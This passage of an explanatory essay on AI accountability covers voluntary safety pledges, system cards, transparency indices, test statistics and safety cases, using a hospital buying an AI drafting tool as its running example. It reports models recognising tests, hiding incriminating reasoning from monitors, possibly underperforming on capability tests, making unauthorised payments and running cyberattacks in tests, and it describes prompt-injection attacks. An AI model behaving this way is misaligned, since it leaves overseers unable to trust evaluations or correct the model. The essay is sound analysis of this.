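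The December dates are still useful because, from 1 January, a journalist or customer can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal would be a reason for suspicion. But hiring an auditor doesn't ensure that anything improves. Two weeks before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. In her view, they also need measurement standards, ways to tell the right outsiders about failed checks, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibility. The accord includes a promise to repair problems, but no outsider has the job of confirming that a company has done so.

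A company could close most of these gaps in a paragraph. For example, it could promise to publish its auditor's name and terms of work by 31 December 2026, and the auditor's conclusions by 30 June 2027. It could also let the auditor list every serious problem that remained after 90 days, and promise not to release a more capable model until the list was empty. Outsiders would then know when the company had missed a deadline, though much would still depend on the auditor's independence.

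Governments and charities still collect vaguer promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the firms that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse quotes the principles' sponsor describing "a human-centred approach" to AI. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to take such an approach.

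### How earlier promises fared

The best-studied precedent is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies, beginning in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft and help outsiders find flaws. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* welcomed the promises to give auditors and researchers access and to reward people who reported problems.

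In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 signatories on public evidence that they had met its criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model) was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

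These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. A company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. The 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have protected their models, but the public had no way to know whether they had kept an important promise. A company that cannot publish details could let an outside specialist inspect its security and publish a conclusion.

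At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so the companies could have promised much more by adopting each other's practices. The assessment covers only the quality of the promises, and a company with a high score might still break them.

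The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 index, none of the eight companies did better than a C+. Such grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement about what matters, so they are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether a company kept a particular promise.

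Even a numerical promise can be hard for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI much smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The promise set an amount and a deadline, but OpenAI had not agreed to report its progress, so outsiders learned of the shortfall from former insiders.

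Undefined words also cause disputes over whether a promise was kept. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. Google considered the launch "experimental", but 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Both sides could have avoided this argument if the promise had defined a model as released once the public can use it.

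### When a company rewrites its promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In 2018, after staff protested its work for the Pentagon, Google listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, *Time* reported that the company had dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that pausing alone while less careful rivals carried on could make the world less safe.

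That argument may be right, and a company should not have to follow a rule that has become harmful. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so anyone who relied on its promise to pause had reason to think the company had taken those rivals into account.

OpenAI handled the same problem differently. In April 2025, it wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This weakens the commitment, because OpenAI could relax its requirements in response to a competitor's conduct. But it also warns outsiders in advance and gives them a condition to check if OpenAI ever uses the exception.

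The timing of a change to a safety threshold can help outsiders judge the reason for it. A company that revises a threshold a year before any model comes near it may simply have learned more about the risk. If it makes the change in the week before a release that would have crossed the threshold, people will probably assume that the release was the reason. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of materially changing their safety frameworks, but it doesn't stop them from making the change.

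The hospital should copy the supplier's important promises into the contract as they stand on the day of signing, so that later changes to the supplier's website don't affect them. The supplier could then ask to change a promise with 90 days' notice and a written reason, and the hospital could refuse or leave without a penalty. The hospital should be equally strict about its own promise on dosing errors. If its nurses catch only 280 of the 300, the board may decide that the 95% target was too ambitious, but it should first publish the failure and stop using the drafts, as it said it would.

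## Documenting the system and how it was made

To check a supplier's claims, the hospital needs a written record of the system, how the supplier built it and the test results. Developers spread this record over several documents. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards, and developers later expanded these into system cards.

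- Datasheet: describes one collection of data. It covers who gathered the data and why, where they got it, whether the people in it agreed, what the developer removed, and which uses to avoid.
- Model card: describes a trained model, with its intended uses, its limits and its test results. Ideally it splits the results by group, so that a hospital can see whether the model makes more mistakes with messages in broken English.
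- System card: describes a model together with the safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring.
- Safety framework: covers a whole company. It sets the levels of risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop.
- Decision log: an internal record of each important decision, with its date, the evidence, the person responsible and any objections. An auditor can use it to check that a review took place before a release and that nobody wrote it up afterwards.

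A system can behave very differently from the model it is built on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of office tasks in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask for approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. A hospital that buys the bare model and writes its own instructions should use the higher figure as its starting estimate.

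These documents can contain a lot of evidence without arguing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is the purpose of a safety case.

### Reading a system card as a judge would

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. A hospital thinking of buying Astra could sort the card's statements by who could disprove them.

The health scores are the easiest to check. On HealthBench Professional, a public test of a model's usefulness and safety in clinical work, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and Sol scored 60.5. Astra's raw score was 68.2, but long answers can earn extra points, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction is 1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which gives the published score. Anyone with access to the model can also rerun the test.

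On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. Neither the change log nor the health section gives the old scores, so a new reader cannot tell how large the mistake was. The dated correction is still a good sign, since a less scrupulous developer could have changed the numbers without a note.

The hospital can't tell how many drafts would be dangerous, even from the right score. Graders award points for meeting a list of criteria, so a score of 64.7 does not mean that 35% of the answers were wrong. The health section also doesn't report whether any of the public test questions were in Astra's training data. If they were, the score could overstate how well the model would handle a new patient's question.

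Other results come partly from outside OpenAI. The hospital should care about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads, because any patient's message could contain them. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. Both results can be right, because the tests used different attacks and Gray Swan allowed for repeated attempts. The hospital should give more weight to Gray Swan's figure, since a real attacker can keep trying. It can also ask Gray Swan to confirm the figure.

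Outsiders cannot check some of OpenAI's most important claims. The company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which outsiders cannot see, and found roughly half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. It identified misbehaviour by examining the model's written reasoning, but it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to the monitors missing misbehaviour.

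The office tasks are better evidence because OpenAI counted what the models did in them. Without the approval policy, Astra caused unwanted outcomes 3.4% of the time, less than a fifth of Sol's rate. It is reasonable to believe that Astra behaves better than Sol, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

OpenAI's admission that Astra is harder to monitor is more credible than the praise around it, because the company had little to gain from making it up. By contrast, the card calls overreach in coding tasks "very low" overall but gives no rate at that point, so nobody could prove the claim false.

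The largest gap is in the information about training data. The card's section on data and training covers this in a single sentence, in which OpenAI states that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The section does not name any sources or describe the people who rated the model's answers. The hospital also cannot tell from the card how often Astra makes mistakes in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for many of its tests and warns that the error rates are not typical.

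### What companies leave blank

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. For example, a company can earn a point by disclosing the five main sources of the data it licensed. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

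The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The fall in scores exaggerates how much companies have changed, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and left all three out in 2025.

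Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so the problem with Astra's health score affects the whole industry.

The index, like the scores for the Biden-era commitments, measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. IBM's score is therefore a reason to expect answers from IBM, but not to think that its models make fewer mistakes.

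More recent studies suggest that the gaps remain. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable "open" models, most of which anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none came with the recipe for its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found uneven progress in how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, and warns that companies increasingly share information in private.

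### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. If OpenAI published exactly how Astra evaded its monitors, it could help people misuse the model. Publishing test questions lets other developers train on them, and a high score then means little. A private test stays useful for longer, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding information, but still a reasonable one. A company may spend heavily to find out which mixture of data produces the best model, and a competitor could copy a published mixture for free. IBM discloses nearly everything on the index and is still in business, but it isn't competing to sell the most capable models, so its data mixtures may be worth less to rivals.

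Outsiders should not accept fear of lawsuits as a reason for describing training data vaguely. After Anthropic's settlement with authors, any developer with a similar library of pirated books had a strong motive to be vague, but the people whose work it took most need the details.

A developer can often protect a secret without omitting the subject from its documentation. It can describe a flaw publicly after repairing it, and it can name the kinds of data it used and their legal basis without giving the proportions. As with security, it can also let an outside specialist read the full record and publish only a conclusion. Partnership on AI is right that private disclosure alone cannot create public trust, because a patient cannot know what the specialist saw. The published conclusion should therefore list the documents the specialist read and any the developer refused to show.

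### What the law requires in writing

Two American states and the EU now oblige developers to document some of what they do:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same developers, if their models reach New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with lighter duties for some open ones |
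| Main documents | A public safety framework; a public report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, for the state | A public safety framework; a public report with each new model | A technical file for regulators; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training data |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, for models that pose systemic risk |
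| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires the report on each model to summarise its abilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers must also update their frameworks every year (ZwillGen, 2025). They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders some reason to believe claims they cannot check.

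New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought the act closer to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, delayed enforcement until January 2027. Davis Polk expects a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to share enforcement with the attorney general.

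Both state laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from a model giving one patient the wrong dose falls far below that threshold. Neither law requires the Astra card to cover health, factual errors, prompt injection or the treatment of teenagers, so OpenAI could drop those parts from its next card.

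Legal requirements for documenting training data go further than the model card. A separate Californian law has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026, according to CalMatters' summary of SB 53. The EU's technical file must cover a model's design, the origin of its data and its energy use, but regulators see it only on request and the public sees only the summary of the data. The hospital should look for the Californian document and the European summary before concluding that a supplier has documented nothing.

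### How documentation fails

Documentation can be late, so the hospital can compare the date on a system card with the first day customers could use the model. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed this check because it came weeks after the launch, while the Astra card would pass.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. Readers can compare a model's card with the previous model's to see which tests have disappeared. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is reasonable if a harder test replaces them, as Gray Swan's did here. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI also removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The chart compared how often its models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored. OpenAI added examples of the behaviour, but readers can no longer make the comparison from the chart.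 Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documents into trading cards, lets people compare models and find gaps in the reporting.

A document may also be too long to use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, a regular reader of these cards admits to skipping parts of a 319-page one. A hospital pharmacist has even less time. The hospital can test the supplier's documents by asking a nurse to find out from them whether the tool should answer questions about children's doses. If the nurse can't find the answer within ten minutes, the documents are too hard to use, even if they are complete.

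Finally, a good document may describe the wrong model. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in September, so a hospital that had saved the original was soon relying on incorrect health scores. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, partly because some figures carried the wrong model's name. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. A buyer has to check that the document matches the version and safeguards it will get.

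### What the hospital should demand

The hospital group can attach this list to the contract:

1. The exact version of the model, the safeguards that come with it, and the documents that describe that combination.
2. A datasheet for the data that the developer used to adapt the model to medical messages, and the public training-data documents for the underlying model.
3. The uses that the developer intends and those it advises against.
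4. The rate of dangerous errors in drafts like the hospital's, with the number of drafts tested and separate results for different groups of patients.
5. Known faults that the developer has not repaired.
6. Every test that the developer ran on medical drafting, including those with bad results, and the reason for dropping any test since the last version.
7. The names of outside testers, and permission for the hospital to speak to them.
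8. The developer's safety framework, and the level of risk it assigns to this model.
9. The entries in the decision log for this release, including any objections.
10. A change log with old and new figures, and an email to the hospital within two working days of any correction.
11. A two-page summary that nurses and patients' representatives have read and understood.

For any item it leaves out, the developer should give a reason and name someone independent who may see the information. A completed fourth entry, with invented figures, might look like this:

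| Item 4 | Dangerous errors in drafts about drugs or symptoms |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Version 3.1, with the hospital's instructions of 11 January 2027 and all safeguards on |
| Messages | 4,000 old messages from the hospital, chosen at random; the developer had not seen them before |
| Definition | An error that could cause serious harm if the patient followed the advice |
| Graders | Two pharmacists whom the hospital employs, with a doctor to settle disagreements |
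| Result | 18 dangerous drafts, or 4.5 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval: 2.7 to 7.1) |
| By language | English: 13 in 3,400 (3.8 per 1,000). Other languages: 5 in 600 (8.3 per 1,000), too few to be sure of a difference |
| Not covered | Messages with photographs; patients under 16 |
| Date and contact | 25 January 2027; the developer's head of clinical safety |
| Valid until | The developer changes the model, or the hospital changes its instructions |

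The board can use this entry to estimate the harm. At 2,000 such messages a day, the model would write about nine dangerous drafts daily. If nurses caught 95% of them, roughly one would reach a patient every two days. The board would have to compare that with the mistakes staff make when they write the replies themselves, which the hospital may never have counted.

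## Testing the system and arguing that it is safe enough

The developer in the hospital example found 18 dangerous drafts in 4,000, which gave the board a failure rate to use in planning. A test that finds no failures is easier to misread, because the true failure rate can still be well above zero.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the hospital tests replies that nurses have already checked. Assume that every reply has the same probability, p, of being harmful, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single reply is harmless is then 1 − p, and the chance that n replies are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians ask which failure rate would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

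(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Replies tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful replies that the bound still allows, at 10,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 in 10,000 | 60 a day |
| 3,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 10 a day |
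| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |

To claim that at most one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the hospital therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even then it could be sending one harmful reply a day. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total, because the 5% now has to cover the chance of one failure as well as the chance of none. If two fail, it needs about 63,000. A developer that repairs the fault has a new system and should restart the count from zero.

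A 95% bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have passed the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, because by Bayes' rule that chance also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

The hospital sends 30,000 replies in three days, so it has plenty to test, but checking them would take far longer. If two pharmacists each spent two minutes on every reply, the work would take 2,000 hours, more than a year for one full-time employee. A good system would also often fail the test. If its true failure rate were half the permitted rate, it would have about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To pass 86% of the time, it would need a rate about one-twentieth of the limit.

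### Failures too rare to test for

The hospital's test was barely practical, and the same kind of test would be impractical for a manufacturer of aircraft controls. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires a test three times that long. Even with 1,000 copies of the software running side by side, the test would take more than 340 years.

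*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that a different statistical approach does not help much. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a long run without failure should give only a 50% chance to another run of the same length. After 30,000 harmless replies, the hospital would have about a 50% chance of sending at least one harmful reply in the next three days.

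Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing, such as good engineering practice and the way failures become rarer as programmers remove faults. They found that combining this evidence with testing helps, but not enough to establish such tiny failure rates for complex software. Formal verification can cover every possible input, but only for a precisely defined property, and nobody has precisely defined "harmful reply".

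This is a strong argument against relying on software alone when a failure would be very serious. A hospital that keeps nurses between the model and the patient can accept a much less reliable model. Developers of frontier AI have a harder problem. Some of the failures they fear could be catastrophic the first time, so they cannot wait for a few failures to estimate the rate.

### When the calculation breaks down

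All these figures are reliable only if test messages resemble real ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI systems admit to being AI. Among 17 text models, the share of direct questions that led to an admission ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the responses, and the choice of model only 10–18%. A developer that tested only one set of neatly phrased questions could therefore get a very misleading result.

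The hospital has a similar problem if its staff write the test messages. A pharmacist will probably spell the drug's name correctly and ask one question at a time, while a patient writing at three in the morning may do neither. Random samples of real messages are better if they cover the whole year, since a sample from July alone would contain few questions about flu.

Trials also have to be independent. Suppose the developer produces 30,000 test messages by rewording 300 originals a hundred times each. If the model handles each original either correctly in every wording or wrongly in every wording, the developer has in effect run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. The British results suggest that wording does matter, so the true bound lies somewhere between the two. A developer that reports only the total of 30,000 leaves out the number of originals, which the hospital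 needs to judge the test.

Grading mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If the pharmacists notice only 80% of harmful replies, the hospital needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) cites an average labelling error rate of 3.3% in some of the most widely used datasets. That is 330 times the failure rate the hospital is trying to rule out, so the hospital would have to check every apparent failure by hand.

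LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical, because people disagree about what makes an answer morally correct. They recommend asking whose values a test measures. Their argument counts against a score for "compassion", because two graders could disagree about a blunt reply to a frightened patient without either being mistaken. The hospital could still test for wrong doses, since pharmacists nearly always agree about those. It could also report what its patients' panel preferred, as long as it did not present this as a measure of ethics.

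### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave differently in a test, just as people often behave better when they know an inspector is watching. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI for deception. The researchers showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

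A model that recognises a test can appear safer or less safe than it would be in real use. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem note that a model may try to pass, or may help with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. They looked for patterns inside models that go with awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened them and measured how the models' behaviour changed. This is more informative than asking a model whether it has noticed the test, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital will rarely have.

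In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models also adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model its user's email address. A short memory file added the user's name and background. The identities came in four groups of 70:

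- famous people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the famous ones
- celebrities from other fields, such as actors and athletes
- ordinary Americans, for comparison

The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude had to say how it would act in an ethical dilemma and how sure it was, estimate its chance of solving a difficult problem, grade another answer, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. The researchers used 100 items for each setup.

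The average effects were small but very unlikely to be due to chance. With the famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. Its grades were also 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of borderline requests. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious than with an ordinary user.

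The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, her identity lowered the model's confidence that it would act as it had said, and 16 of these drops were statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on another company's model, GLM-5.2, different people produced the largest effects, so avoiding a few famous names would not solve the problem.

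The researchers do not know why the effect occurs, and their findings do not show that the models meant to deceive anyone. But safety researchers and AI companies' own staff run many of the tests that safety claims depend on, so if a model treats them differently, their results will not represent how it behaves with other users. Reading the model's reasoning would rarely reveal this. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials.

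Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, concludes that testers must also observe models when the models do not detect that they are being watched. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use do not let testers anticipate new problems. Both are right, and the hospital can use both approaches. Before launch, it can send the system unusual and dangerous messages from accounts that look like any nurse's account. After launch, pharmacists can recheck a random sample of the replies patients received, which the model cannot distinguish from the rest.

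### Building a safety case

No single test can show that a system is safe enough, so the argument has to combine several imperfect pieces of evidence. A safety case sets out that argument in writing. Britain made offshore oil and gas operators write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the method is also common in aviation, railways and nuclear power.

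A safety case contains a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call "defeaters". For example, the nurses might have known which drafts contained planted errors. The test results would then be accurate but would not support the claim.

The hospital could build a small safety case for the 2,000 daily drafts about drugs or symptoms like this:

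1. State the claim. From 1 July to 31 December 2027, fewer than one harmful reply a day, on average, will reach patients from these drafts. A harmful reply is one that could cause serious harm if the patient followed it.
2. Set out the argument. A harmful reply reaches a patient only if the model writes a dangerous draft and the nurse misses it. The hospital can therefore multiply the number of dangerous drafts by the share that nurses miss.
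3. Add the evidence. In the developer's test, the rate of dangerous drafts was 4.5 per 1,000, and at worst 7.1, which would mean about 14 a day. Suppose the nurses then catch 291 of the 300 planted dosing errors. They miss 3%, and at worst about 5.2%. Using the worst figure in each case, about 0.74 harmful replies a day would reach patients, which is below the limit. The best estimate is one every four days.
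4. Look for doubts, and investigate each one.
5. Change the system or the claim if a doubt turns out to be justified.
6. Write down when the case lapses, and what happens then.

The fourth step might produce these results:

| Doubt | How the hospital investigates | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses may be worse at spotting dangers other than wrong doses | It plants 300 drafts that overlook an urgent symptom | Nurses catch only 255, or 85%, so about two harmful replies a day could get through |
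| The model's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones | It plants the 18 dangerous drafts that the model really wrote | Nurses catch 17, but with so few drafts they could still be missing almost one in four |
| Patients may now write differently from those in the old messages | Pharmacists recheck one in ten of the replies sent | It will know only after launch |
| Nurses may pay less attention once the test is over | It goes on planting 50 errors a month | It will know only after launch |

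The original claim fails because the nurses did poorly on urgent symptoms, and planting more wrong doses wouldn't fix that. The hospital decides that staff will write every reply to a message that mentions a symptom, even when the patient is mainly asking about a drug. It limits the claim to drafts about drugs alone. For dosing errors, 0.74 a day is still an upper estimate, because these drafts cannot contain more dangerous errors than the whole group did.

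The second doubt remains. If nurses really missed almost a quarter of the model's own errors, more than three harmful replies a day could reach patients. The hospital should collect more of the model's errors and repeat that test before launch. If it launches first, it has to admit that the claim rests on an assumption about how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

The case would lapse as soon as any of these things happened:

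- The developer changes the model, or the hospital changes its instructions.
- Nurses catch fewer than 45 of the 50 planted errors in any month.
- Pharmacists find more than three harmful replies in 30 days. At one harmful reply a day, a check of one in ten would find about three.
- Nurses have less than a minute for each draft for a whole week, for instance because of staff shortages.
- The year ends, unless the board has approved a new case.

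Staff would then write the replies themselves until the board approved a revised case. The board should name someone who can stop the drafts the same day, since a condition has little effect if everyone waits for the next monthly meeting.

The other 8,000 daily drafts are outside this case, and they could be the bigger danger. Suppose the developer tested 6,000 drafts about appointments and other routine matters and found none dangerous. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as one in 2,000, or four dangerous drafts a day, and nurses spend only ten seconds on each of the 8,000. The hospital needs a separate case for those drafts. It could start by having the software send any draft that mentions a drug to the slower queue.

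### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Frontier developers have begun to write similar arguments about much larger harms. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models as the first thing like a safety case from a model developer. The company's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is far more ambitious. It covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

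The part on misalignment, or models acting against their developer's intentions, deals mainly with Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Its argument has eight claims, which fit together roughly as follows:

- The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely if it would affect the models' behaviour everywhere, and should do little harm if it appears only in particular contexts.
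- If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic is less sure of this for misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.
- Anthropic has considered the right threats, and the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

A safety case should be revised in response to bad news, as Anthropic's was. Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" in February to "low" because its models carried out cyberattacks during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

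The weak point in Anthropic's case is how the evidence combines. Anthropic supports its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss a dangerous model one time in five would both miss it only one time in 25. But if a model could fool both by recognising that it was being tested, they might both miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

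#### What METR concluded in October

On 20 October, METR, the research group that also analysed the Hugging Face breach, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so they did not have that access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

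Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

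A headline such as "METR agrees that risk is low" would therefore be misleading, because the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. A safety case based on good safeguards might still hold after an upgrade, but one based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so the reviewers' agreement in October is weak evidence about the next model. A case based on limited capabilities also requires measuring them correctly, and a model that detects a test might underperform on it.

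The finding about monitoring shows why access matters. Someone who read only the public version would have drawn a more favourable conclusion than the reviewers did, and would have had no way to know this. The reviewers still had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own tests, which limits how much assurance even a critical review can provide.

#### METR's other reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited capabilities and partly from experience with earlier models. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks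 without a major incident.

Evidence from public use arrives only after release, too late to prevent the first harm. It also depends on someone looking for incidents, as Anthropic's unnoticed break-ins showed.

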